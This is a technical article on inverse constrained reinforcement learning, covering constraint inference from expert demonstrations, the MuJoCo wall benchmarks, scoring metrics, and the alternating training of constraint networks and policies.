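# Inferring constraints from demonstrations in continuous control: neural, Bayesian and soft-constraint inverse constrained reinforcement learning

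## What inverse constrained reinforcement learning is given and what it must find

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers the limits an expert respects from recordings of the expert's behaviour, given the expert's goal. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A reward for driving might count the minutes saved on a trip. Human drivers want to save minutes too, but they also keep a gap to the car in front, which that reward doesn't include. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that drivers choose this gap, and an informal speed limit, according to traffic, weather, the rules of the road and social norms. That makes both hard to write down by hand. An ICRL method estimates these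 limits from recordings of such drivers and the reward for saving time.

### The constrained decision problem

A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the cars. An action $a$ is what the agent does next, such as braking by a certain amount. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ is the sequence of states and actions that results from following a policy. The reward $r(s,a)$ scores a single step. The cost $c(s,a)$ is the penalty score that a constraint gives to the same step, and the budget $\varepsilon$ is the total cost allowed. Together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, these make up a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The task in a CMDP is to find the policy that solves

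$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces, $T$ is the last time step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A problem with several constraints has a cost and a budget for each.

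If costs are never negative, a budget of zero gives a hard constraint. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are, so no trajectory may incur any cost at any step. A positive budget gives a soft constraint, which limits the average cost but lets individual trajectories exceed the budget. Suppose that a fast road costs 1 per trip, a slow road costs nothing, and the budget is 0.3. The best policy must then choose at random, taking the fast road on 30% of trips, each of which exceeds the budget. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that some CMDPs have only random optimal policies, whereas a problem without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy.

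Some authors impose the hard constraint at each time step. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) require $c(s_t,a_t) \le 0$ with probability 1 at every time $t$, so negative values are permitted. A chance constraint lowers the required probability to, say, 95%.

### Inputs and outputs

An ICRL learner has demonstration trajectories from an expert who respects the constraint, the reward and, in most methods, a simulator for trying out policies. It does not have $c$. The simulator and reward without the unknown constraint are called the nominal environment. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular road may have a limit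 of 100 km/h, and a particular engine may manage only 4 m/s².

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a cartoon in which two bridges lead towards a goal. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion occupies it. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. The expert takes the longer route, and that detour is the only evidence of the lion in the data.

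The learner must use these inputs to produce a cost function and a policy that obeys it. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a cost function as correct if and only if the expert's policy is optimal in the CMDP with that cost. The cost function is also useful without the policy, because a new agent with a different body or reward can train under it.

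Not every method guarantees both outputs. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) call the task inverse constraint learning and regard exact recovery of the constraint as the wrong target for realistic problems. They prove the weaker but useful result that a policy trained under a constraint found by their method earns at least the expert's reward and, in the limit of many rounds, violates the true constraint no more than the expert does. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) learn a policy but no cost function.

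ICRL differs from constrained inverse optimal control, a parallel line of work on the same question, mainly in its use of a simulator. Constrained inverse optimal control looks for constraints under which the demonstrations satisfy the mathematical conditions for a constrained optimum. Zhang and colleagues explain that its methods typically need the equations of motion and a constraint of known form, such as a box whose corners are unknown. ICRL can do without either, but it usually needs a great deal of trial and error, during which the agent may break the constraint it is trying to learn. This is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a real robot.

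### Why the reward has to be known

Inferring a reward from behaviour, called inverse reinforcement learning, is ambiguous even without constraints, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so it fits any behaviour. An unknown constraint adds to the ambiguity. For example, if a recording shows a driver staying 30 metres behind a lorry, the driver could regard anything closer as forbidden or could be in no hurry.

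The choice between explanations matters when the environment changes. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give an example with two paths. The shortest path earns a reward of 10 and passes through a certain state, while the next shortest earns 9 and avoids it. The expert always takes the second path. The state may be forbidden, or entering it may carry an extra penalty of, say, 1.1, which would reduce the shortest path's reward to 8.9. If the second path earns only 8.8 in a new environment, an agent that has learned the prohibition still takes it, but an agent that has learned the penalty takes the shortest path because 8.9 is higher.

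ICRL methods therefore generally take the reward as given. If the expert passes up an action that would have earned more under this known reward, a constraint must have ruled it out. Yue and colleagues express this as a condition on the cost in problems with finitely many states and actions. An action the expert never takes must have a higher expected cost than the expert's own choices if it would earn more than they do, and must not if it would earn the same or less.

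The weakness of this assumption is that errors in the reward become errors in the constraint. If a driver stays well behind the car ahead to save fuel, but the reward counts only time, the method may infer a minimum-gap rule that does not exist. Lindner and colleagues call the assumption often unrealistic, because drivers have different routes and styles that nobody has written down. Their own method needs no reward. It describes each policy by the average values of chosen features and accepts any policy whose averages are a weighted mix of those in the safe demonstrations. Such a policy is guaranteed to be safe if the costs are linear in the features. Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task, which seems a fair description of what the method gives up for its safety guarantee.

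Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, instead estimate rewards and constraints together from a group of experts with different preferences, but have tested this only on grid worlds. As a compromise, in a study of people walking around an obstacle, Scobee and Sastry first learned the reward from people crossing the same kind of space without the obstacle. This works where someone can record the expert without the constraint, which is rarely possible for motorway driving.

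### The maximum entropy model and the smallest constraint

Even with a known reward, many constraints fit the same demonstrations, and a method needs some way to score them. Most ICRL methods use the maximum entropy model, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed for noisy data on driving and navigation. Let $C$ be a set of forbidden state-action pairs and $r(\tau)$ the total reward of a trajectory. The model gives each trajectory the probability

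$$p(\tau \mid C) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\exp(\beta\, r(\tau))}{Z(C)} & \text{if } \tau \text{ contains no pair in } C,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$Z(C)$ is the sum of $\exp(\beta\, r(\tau))$ over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks high-reward trajectories. At $\beta = 0$ all permitted trajectories are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the expert comes closer to always picking a permitted trajectory with the highest reward. The formula is exact only if each action has a deterministic outcome, so stochastic environments need a variant.

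Adding a third, still longer road to the two bridges shows how the model ranks constraints. Suppose the lower bridge, upper bridge and long road earn rewards of 2, 1 and 0, with $\beta = 1$. With no bans, the expert's route over the upper bridge has probability 0.24. Banning the lower bridge raises this to 0.73. Banning only the long road raises it to just 0.27, because few travellers would have taken that road anyway. Banning both raises it to 1.

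The constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do therefore scores highest. Scobee and Sastry point out that maximum likelihood always selects the most restrictive constraint if every set of state-action pairs is a candidate. That constraint fits the data perfectly but is of little use for a new task, because it forbids every road missing from the recordings.

Methods therefore prefer the smallest constraint that accounts for the data. In the example, the ban on the lower bridge explains most of the data and the ban on the long road adds much less, so the smaller constraint leaves the long road open. The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates this with a map where three different sets of blocked regions fit one path, but only the block in the central row explains the expert's detour. In continuous problems, where counting forbidden pairs is impossible, methods usually add a term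 to the training objective that penalises how much cost the learned constraint assigns.

Scobee and Sastry applied the model to small discrete problems using a greedy search. The search starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the state, action or feature whose prohibition rules out the most probable undemonstrated behaviour. It stops when another addition barely improves the fit. Given the paths of 16 volunteers, mapped onto a grid of one-foot cells, the search found the central obstacle but also wrongly marked three cells outside it.

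A preference for small constraints only breaks ties, and it can miss real constraints. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, the true constraints included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The search missed this ban because an agent heading for the goal would rarely make that move anyway. A stopping rule also doesn't reliably prevent false constraints. The method of Shah and colleagues, which uses a similar greedy search, correctly marked water tiles as forbidden but also marked several ordinary tiles that neither kind of expert had visited.

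More varied demonstrations make the constraint easier to identify, but certainty is hard to reach. For finite problems, Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the data determine the constraint uniquely up to scale. The condition requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and a continuous problem has infinitely many such pairs.

### Continuous spaces and training under a known constraint

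The greedy search also needs a list of candidate constraints, which is infinite when states and actions are continuous. Forbidding a single point generally removes no probability, so it would not improve the score. One solution is to divide the space into cells. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) demonstrates this on a two-dimensional pendulum, but ten cells along each of ten dimensions would make ten billion cells. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network trained on the same likelihood. The network outputs a feasibility score $\phi(s,a)$ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), and the cost is $1 - \phi(s,a)$.

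The learner must then be able to find a good policy under a given cost. Two general-purpose algorithms for training policies in continuous spaces are used repeatedly in this field. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) collects fresh trajectories with the current policy and improves that policy in small steps. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) also reuses stored experience from earlier policies and adds a bonus for keeping actions random.

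In their basic form, both maximise a reward and know nothing of budgets. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, an adjustable weight on the cost, closes that gap. Write $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected discounted totals of reward and cost. The constrained problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \varepsilon\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r - \lambda c$, which PPO or SAC can handle. Kim and colleagues describe the simplest form of the loop, which starts with $\lambda = 0$, trains a policy and measures its cost. It then changes $\lambda$ in proportion to $J_c(\pi) - \varepsilon$, never letting it fall below zero, and trains again. The penalty grows while the policy's cost is above $\varepsilon$ and shrinks when it is below.

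Their version returns an even mixture of the policies from all rounds. This can matter, as in the earlier example with two roads. The best policy there always takes the fast road if $\lambda$ is slightly too low and never takes it if $\lambda$ is slightly too high, so only a mixture reaches 30%.

Yue and colleagues show that the min-max problem has the same optimal value as the original one if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the budget. A hard constraint with $\varepsilon = 0$ and non-negative costs cannot meet the second condition, because no policy can have a negative cost. With constraint networks, no policy would satisfy a budget of exactly zero, because the networks' scores never quite reach 1 and every step therefore has a small positive cost. Anwar and colleagues set out to learn hard constraints, but for this reason they train their policies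 with a very small positive budget, which in practice enforces a tight soft constraint.

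## Building a test task with a known constraint

Nobody knows the true constraints of human drivers, so researchers cannot use recordings of real traffic to check whether a method has inferred the right ones. For their benchmark, Liu and colleagues therefore added a constraint of their own to a simulator, trained an artificial expert to respect it, and gave each ICRL method the expert's trajectories but not the constraint. They could then check each method's results against the constraint they had added.

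Earlier research groups mostly built their own tests, which made results hard to compare. Many used grid worlds, and others used robot arms or hands that few laboratories own. Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks with safety rules, tests whether an agent can obey a given constraint, not whether it can infer one.

### Placing a wall in a simulator

The benchmark's robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in research on robot control. At each step the agent receives a list of numbers describing the robot (the observation) and returns a list of motor commands (the action). Liu and colleagues took five MuJoCo robots, adjusted some of the rewards, and forbade part of the horizontal axis $x$.

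| Task | Robot | Observation dimensions | Action dimensions | Longest episode (steps) | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | Two-legged runner | 18 | 6 | 1,000 | $x \ge -3$ |
| Blocked Ant | Four-legged walker | 113 | 8 | 500 | $x \ge -3$ |
| Biased Pendulum | Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 1 | 100 | $x \ge -0.015$ |
| Blocked Walker | Two-legged walker | 18 | 6 | 500 | $x \ge -3$ |
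| Blocked Swimmer | Three segments joined by two rotors | 10 | 2 | 500 | $x \le 0.5$ |

Each wall blocks the robot from going where the reward would otherwise lead it. The half-cheetah, ant and walker are rewarded for covering distance and move backward more easily, so their wall is behind them. The swimmer moves forward more easily, so its wall is in front. In Biased Pendulum, the reward per step is 0.1 if the cart is at $x \ge 0$ and rises to 1 as the cart moves left to $-0.01$. The wall is at $-0.015$, so the best policy balances the pole while keeping the cart in the strip between these two points, which is 0.005 units wide. The benchmark also has two highway tasks, one with a speed limit and one with a minimum gap.

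### Checking that the constraint matters

A test task needs a constraint that changes the expert's behavior. If a wall blocks only places the robot would not go anyway, the expert behaves the same with or without it, and a method that learned nothing would pass. Liu and colleagues therefore trained two policies on each task. One used plain PPO and received only the reward, while the other also received the true cost. The first tended to cross the wall to collect more reward, while the second learned to stay on the permitted side, usually for less reward. They chose the thresholds by experiment so that this difference would appear.

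The informed policy also shows whether an agent that knows the constraint can do the task. If it can't, a poor score for an ICRL method is little evidence of how well the method inferred the constraint. Liu and colleagues rejected some stricter highway limits for this reason.

Zhang and colleagues sort their MuJoCo tasks by how directly the reward pushes the robot towards the limit. If the reward is forward speed and the constraint is a speed limit, almost any increase in reward brings the robot closer to a violation. A position limit is less direct, because an action changes the robot's speed first and its position only later. A method that looks just a few steps ahead may miss a violation of a position limit.

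### Training the expert and keeping its trajectories

The expert is trained with PPO-Lagrange, which is PPO with the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ described earlier. The true cost is 1 at any step that breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. After each batch of trajectories, the algorithm estimates two advantages for each action. $A^r$ is how much more reward followed the action than is usual from that state, and $A^c$ is the same for cost. It then updates the policy to favour actions with a high combined advantage $A = A^r - \lambda A^c$, and adjusts $\lambda$.

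PPO's small steps come from a cap on this update. If $\rho$ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\omega,\, 1+\omega)\,A\big),$$

where clip cuts $\rho$ off at the two limits and $\omega$ is a small number. Once a good action has become more than $1+\omega$ times as likely as before, making it more likely still brings no further gain.

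Liu and colleagues then ran the trained expert, discarding every trajectory that violated the true constraint, until they had enough trajectories that satisfied it. The benchmark can also include the violating trajectories, to test how methods handle imperfect experts.

This filter guarantees that the demonstrations are safe, but not that they earn as much reward as the constraint allows. On some of the easier tasks, ICRL agents did better than the PPO-Lagrange expert. This is a problem because ICRL treats forgone reward as evidence of a prohibition, and an expert that misses reward through incomplete training produces the same kind of evidence. So although the benchmark's constraint is known exactly, the behaviour it should produce is known only approximately.

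### What a wall on one coordinate cannot show

All five robot tasks have the same kind of constraint, a single threshold on $x$. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the lack of variety but argue that the tasks are still hard, because a method must find which input is constrained and then recover the exact threshold. Finding the input does seem hard, particularly for the ant, which has 113 inputs.

The second part is more doubtful. A half-cheetah expert that runs forward from the start never goes near $-3$, so its trajectories would be the same if the wall were at $-1$. A learned constraint that forbids everything behind the start would produce the same forward run and score. The error would matter only in a new task that required the robot to reach a point such as $x=-2$.

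A task with a single wall also cannot show whether a method can learn rules that combine several quantities, such as a following distance that grows with speed. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, give some evidence that this limitation matters. They applied the method of Anwar and colleagues to two versions of a cart-and-pole task. It found the right constraint when the cart simply had to stay at $x \ge 0.2$, but failed when the rule forbade pushing right beyond $x=1$ and pushing left beyond $x=-1$, which involves both position and action. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that the method may suit only simple constraints or may need careful tuning for each new one, but their experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

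### Scoring the policy

The benchmark scores a learned constraint indirectly, by testing the policy trained under it. The violation rate is the share of test episodes in which the policy breaks the true constraint at least once. The feasible reward is the reward the policy collects before its first violation, averaged over episodes.

Neither is informative alone, as three invented half-cheetah policies show. The first stands still. The second runs forward and earns a reward of 4,000 in 95 of 100 episodes, but in the other five it backs through the wall, stays there for 900 steps and earns 20. The third runs back and forth, earns 3,900, and crosses the wall on the last of its 1,000 steps in every episode.

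| Policy | Violation rate | Share of steps in violation | Feasible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Usually runs forward | 5% | 4.5% | 3,801 |
| Crosses on the last step | 100% | 0.1% | 3,900 |

A policy that does nothing has a violation rate of zero, and one that always breaks the constraint has the highest feasible reward. In a maze test by Zhang and colleagues, the imitation method IQ-Learn came close to the first case, spending only 0.1% of its steps in forbidden areas but reaching the goal from just 5 of 20 starting points.

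The middle column is there because researchers count violations differently. Zhang and colleagues count steps, whereas *ILCL* (2025), which introduces a method for learning constraints on how events unfold over time, counts a whole episode as violated if any step is. The third policy does almost perfectly by the first count but very badly by the second. Counting steps shows how long a violation lasts, while counting episodes is better suited to hard constraints, which do not allow even one violating step.

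Feasible reward also has two meanings. Liu and colleagues define it as the reward before the first violation, but some of their table captions describe it as the reward from trajectories with no violation. Under that second definition, the third policy would have no reward to count. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the first definition and divide the result by the expert's reward. This lets them average over tasks with very different reward scales, and it gives a reference point for tasks such as Blocked Ant, where a robot collects a bonus just for keeping its balance.

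### Scoring the constraint itself

A policy can score well even when the learned constraint is wrong. Liu and colleagues showed this on four 7-by-7 grid worlds, which are small enough to draw the learned constraint as a map. Three of their four baseline methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's, but the learned constraints differed significantly from the true ones and were too restrictive in most settings.

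Gaurav and colleagues measure the error directly. They lay an evenly spaced grid $G$ over states and actions and compute the mean squared difference between the learned cost $\hat c$ and the true cost $c$:

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{(s,a)\in G}\big(\hat c(s,a)-c(s,a)\big)^2 .$$

For the ant and half-cheetah, they moved the wall to $-1$ and used 101 points between $-5$ and $5$. A network that forbade nothing would be wrong at the 40 points beyond the wall and would score 0.40. On the ant, their own method scored 0.07, while the method of Anwar and colleagues scored 0.41, no better than having no constraint.

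The grid was manageable only because the constraint network received a single number, the coordinate along which the wall was placed. A grid over all 113 inputs of Blocked Ant would be impossibly large. Supplying only that coordinate also removes the difficulty of finding the relevant input. The measure weights every grid point equally, including those that no robot would ever reach.

A known constraint also makes it possible to check the network by training it directly on the correct answers. Any remaining error comes from the network's design, not from the inference. Gaurav and colleagues found that two hidden layers of 64 units reduced the error to 0.00 on all six tasks they checked, while a single layer left an error of 0.09 on one of the grid worlds.

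Their second measure compares where the policy and the expert spend their time. It counts each one's visits to every grid cell, scales each set of counts to add up to 1, and computes the Wasserstein distance between them. This distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort is the share of visits moved multiplied by how far they move. It is large for a policy that stands still while the expert runs, but it can be small for a policy that has copied the expert without learning a usable constraint.

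The two measures can rank methods differently. On the half-cheetah task, Gaurav and colleagues' method had a much lower constraint error than Anwar and colleagues' method (0.05 against 0.35), but a larger average distance from the expert's visits (10.2 against 7.5). The difference in distance may be chance, because scores varied widely between training runs. Gaurav and colleagues attribute it to policy training that failed to find the best policy under a good constraint. If they are right, anyone who scored only behaviour would have wrongly attributed the larger distance to the constraint.

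For constraints that form a region on a map, Zhang and colleagues use the overlap between the predicted unsafe region $\hat U$ and the true one $U^\star$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|\hat U \cap U^\star|}{|\hat U \cup U^\star|}.$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. A score of 1 means that the regions coincide, and 0 means that they don't overlap. Zhang and colleagues compute the score on a 161-by-161 grid of positions with the velocity set to zero, so it does not test whether the learned constraint wrongly depends on speed.

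The choice of threshold matters more. Different methods produce costs on different scales, so Zhang and colleagues always label the 15% of grid points with the highest cost as unsafe. Because this fixes the size of the predicted region in advance, the score doesn't penalize a method that would forbid half the maze at its own threshold, even though Liu and colleagues found excessive constraints in their grid worlds. The rule also limits the best possible score. If the true region covers 10% of the grid, even a perfect ranking of the points gives an overlap of only 0.67.

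### The four baselines

Liu and colleagues supply four methods for comparison:

- Maximum entropy constraint learning (MECL) trains a constraint network on the maximum entropy likelihood, as Anwar and colleagues did, and trains the policy with PPO-Lagrange.
- Generative adversarial constraint learning (GACL) trains a network to score expert behaviour near 1 and violations near 0, then adds the logarithm of the score to the reward, so that a score near 0 becomes a huge penalty.
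- Binary classifier constraint learning (BC2L) trains an ordinary classifier to separate expert trajectories from the policy's and uses PPO-Lagrange to keep the policy within the resulting constraint.
- Variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL) learns a probability distribution over the feasibility score of each state and action in place of a single value.

None of the four was best on every MuJoCo task. The benchmark soon became a common reference. For instance, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues followed the same procedure on five MuJoCo tasks and two highway tasks in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

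### Newer tasks

Later suites have more varied constraints. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists ten MuJoCo tasks, five of which limit something other than position. Two cap forward speed, at 0.5 for the ant and 1 for the walker. Two cap the angular velocity of the legs, one for the ant and one for a one-legged hopper, and the fifth caps the walker's thigh angle. Each constraint is still a threshold on one kind of quantity.

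Zhang and colleagues (2026) use five tasks of this type, with 50,000 recorded expert steps for each. A task's constraint may differ from that of the task with the same name in the original benchmark. The original "Blocked Ant" has a wall at $x=-3$, but their version limits the combined angular velocity of four joints, and its observations have 27 dimensions instead of 113.

Their four two-dimensional mazes are a bigger departure, because the forbidden regions include a disk and a zigzag. The expert needs no training. A shortest-path algorithm uses the true map to plan each route, and a simple controller follows it. The same planner and controller also provide a baseline for violations. Even with the true map, the controller cut corners and spent between 2% and 6% of its steps in forbidden areas in three of the mazes. A learned constraint that leads to 4% violations in such a maze may therefore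 be correct.

*ILCL* tests transfer, which the original benchmark leaves out. After learning a constraint in one environment, the researchers created 10, 4 and 4 new environments for their three tasks and trained a new policy in each under the learned constraint. They then ran 1,000 trajectories with varied starts or goals. A constraint that only kept a robot on the expert's old route would probably fail this test.

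## Training a constraint network and a policy in turn

The maximum entropy baseline in the benchmark is an algorithm that Anwar and colleagues published in 2021, and many later methods for continuous problems modify some part of it. The algorithm trains two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the constraint. The policy is trained to obey the current constraint, and the constraint network is trained by comparing the policy's trajectories with the expert's, so the algorithm alternates between them, starting from random guesses.

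### Replacing the list of forbidden pairs

The maximum entropy model in effect multiplies each trajectory's weight by an indicator, which is 1 if every step is allowed and 0 otherwise. An indicator cannot be trained by small adjustments, because it jumps from 1 to 0 with nothing in between. Anwar and colleagues replace it with the product of the constraint network's scores:

$$\phi_\theta(\tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \phi_\theta(s_t,a_t).$$

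Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The cost of the whole trajectory is $1-\phi_\theta(\tau)$.

As Liu and colleagues point out, a product is stricter than a sum of costs, because one step with a score near 0 brings the whole trajectory's score close to 0. This suits a hard constraint, but small shortfalls from 1 also compound over a long episode. If each of 1,000 steps scores 0.999, the trajectory scores $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$ and has a cost of 0.63, although no single step looks like a violation. The discounted sum of the same step costs, with a discount factor of 0.99, would be only about 0.1. For a 1,000-step trajectory to score 0.99, its steps must average about 0.99999.

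### The gradient

Training aims to make the expert's $N$ trajectories as probable as possible. Their average log-likelihood is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\beta r(\tau_i) + \log \phi_\theta(\tau_i)\big] - \log Z_\theta, \qquad Z_\theta = \int e^{\beta r(\tau)}\phi_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The sum alone would be highest if the network allowed everything. But $Z_\theta$ is large when many high-reward trajectories are allowed, and a large $Z_\theta$ lowers the likelihood. The likelihood is therefore higher for a network that allows what the expert did and blocks other ways to earn a high reward.

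To improve the network, the algorithm needs the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$, which gives the direction in which to change $\theta$. The reward term drops out because it does not depend on $\theta$. The gradient of $\log Z_\theta$ follows from the identity $\nabla\phi = \phi\,\nabla\log\phi$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta = \frac{1}{Z_\theta}\int e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\nabla_\theta\phi_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau = \int \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\phi_\theta(\tau)}{Z_\theta}\,\nabla_\theta \log\phi_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

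The fraction in the last integral is the probability that the maximum entropy model gives to $\tau$ under the current network. Nobody can compute an integral over all trajectories of a robot, but this one is an average over the trajectories of a policy, and a simulator can produce samples of those. With $M$ sampled trajectories $\hat\tau_j$, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \phi_\theta(s_t^{i},a_t^{i}) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \phi_\theta(\hat s_t^{j},\hat a_t^{j}).$$

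The expert term raises the scores of steps the expert took, and the policy term lowers the scores of steps the current policy took. The two terms cancel for steps that both took equally often, so scores fall only where the policy goes more often than the expert. The reward no longer appears in the formula, but it still affects the scores because it determines where the policy goes.

However, the terms cancel only on average. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, conflicting updates where the policy and expert overlap can slow training and lead the network to mark safe states as forbidden. In a 2024 remedy described in the survey, Peng and Billard first identify the policy data that are reliably infeasible, then train the classifier only on those and the expert's data.

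### Keeping the constraint small

To favour small constraints, Anwar and colleagues add a regulariser, an extra term in the objective that rewards scores near 1:

$$R(\theta) = -\delta \sum_{\tau} \big(1-\phi_\theta(\tau)\big), \qquad 0 \le \delta < 1 .$$

The sum covers both the expert's trajectories and the policy's. In the experiments, $\delta$ was 0.5 or 0.6.

As a simplified example, suppose that episodes last one step, that $R$ uses averages in place of sums, and that the policy visits a place in 12% of episodes and the expert in 10%. The likelihood gradient alone would push the place's score down to 0, even though such a small difference may be due to chance. With $\delta = 0.5$, the regulariser makes the score rise towards 1 if it starts above 0.18. If the policy visits a place and the expert never does, the score still falls to 0, because the regulariser's push is always weaker than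 the likelihood gradient's when $\delta$ is below 1.

The product weakens this protection in long episodes. The regulariser's gradient with respect to one step's score is proportional to the product of all the other scores. If 1,000 steps score 0.99 each, that product is about 0.00004, and the regulariser has almost no effect. As written, it affects long trajectories only once their scores are already very close to 1.

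### The forward step

The forward step trains the policy whose trajectories the gradient needs. It solves

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) + \frac{1}{\beta}\mathcal{H}(\pi) - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[1-\phi_\theta(\tau)\big] - \varepsilon\Big),$$

using PPO for the policy and small gradient steps for the multiplier $\lambda$. The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ measures how random the policy is. Including it spreads probability over trajectories that are equally good, as the maximum entropy model requires.

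A budget of zero would make $\lambda$ rise at every update, because no policy can meet it under a constraint network. The penalty would eventually outweigh the reward, and training would push the policy toward the highest scores regardless of its task. A small positive budget allows $\lambda$ to stop rising. Anwar and colleagues describe their budget as very small, but their table of settings lists it as 0.0, which may be due to rounding. If it was exactly zero, the method worked only because training ended before $\lambda$ grew too large.

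The policy from the forward step also only approximates the one in the gradient formula. The maximum entropy model multiplies a trajectory's weight by $\phi_\theta(\tau)$, whereas the forward step, for a given $\lambda$, multiplies it by $e^{-\beta\lambda(1-\phi_\theta(\tau))}$. The two agree if every score is 0 or 1 and $\lambda$ is very large. For a trajectory that scores 0.5, the model keeps half the weight, but the forward step keeps less than 1% if $\beta\lambda = 10$. Anwar and colleagues' proof that the two policies are the same uses a separate $\lambda$ for each trajectory, while training uses a single $\lambda$ for all of them. They also set the entropy bonus to 0.0 in their experiments. The gradient is therefore better seen as a sensible rule for updating the network than as exact maximum likelihood.

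### The complete loop

1. Give the policy and the constraint network random weights.
2. Train the policy and $\lambda$ under the current constraint network (the forward step).
3. Run the policy in the simulator and record its trajectories.
4. Adjust $\theta$ using the expert term, the policy term and the regulariser (the constraint update).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to ten times without retraining the policy.
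6. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Step 5 saves time because training a policy is by far the slowest part. It uses importance sampling to reweight trajectories from an out-of-date policy, and it stops the updates early if that policy becomes too outdated.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the same alternation, following the version by Kim and colleagues. An outer loop trains a classifier to separate the policy's states from the expert's, and an inner loop trains a policy under that classifier. The result helps to build a control barrier function, which a controller uses to keep a system inside a safe region.

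### Why one round is not enough

Training one unconstrained policy and fitting a classifier once to separate its data from the expert's can put the constraint boundary in the wrong place. Consider a robot on a line, where the expert goes no further than $x=-3$ and the first policy spends nearly all its time at $x=-10$. Any boundary between these points separates the two sets of data perfectly. Suppose that each update puts the boundary halfway between $x=-3$ and the current policy's position, and that the next policy goes right up to the new boundary because the reward is higher there.

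| Round | Policy's position | New boundary | Distance from $-3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −6.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | −6.5 | −4.75 | 1.75 |
| 3 | −4.75 | −3.88 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −3.88 | −3.44 | 0.44 |
| 5 | −3.44 | −3.22 | 0.22 |
| 6 | −3.22 | −3.11 | 0.11 |
| 7 | −3.11 | −3.05 | 0.05 |

The gap starts at 7, halves every round and falls below 0.1 after the seventh round. The first classifier makes no errors on its own data, but it allows 3.5 units of forbidden ground. The next policy goes straight there, which supplies the data the classifier lacked.

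Real training is less regular. A robot that walks to $-10$ generates data along the way, so the first boundary may land close to $-3$. Later rounds are still necessary if closing one route makes another attractive. In the cartoon with the lion, a policy that can no longer use the lower bridge may wade across the river, which does not appear in the first policy's trajectories.

The boundary in this example approaches the edge of the expert's data, which may not be where the wall is. The two differ, for instance, when the half-cheetah expert only runs forward.

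### The first experiments

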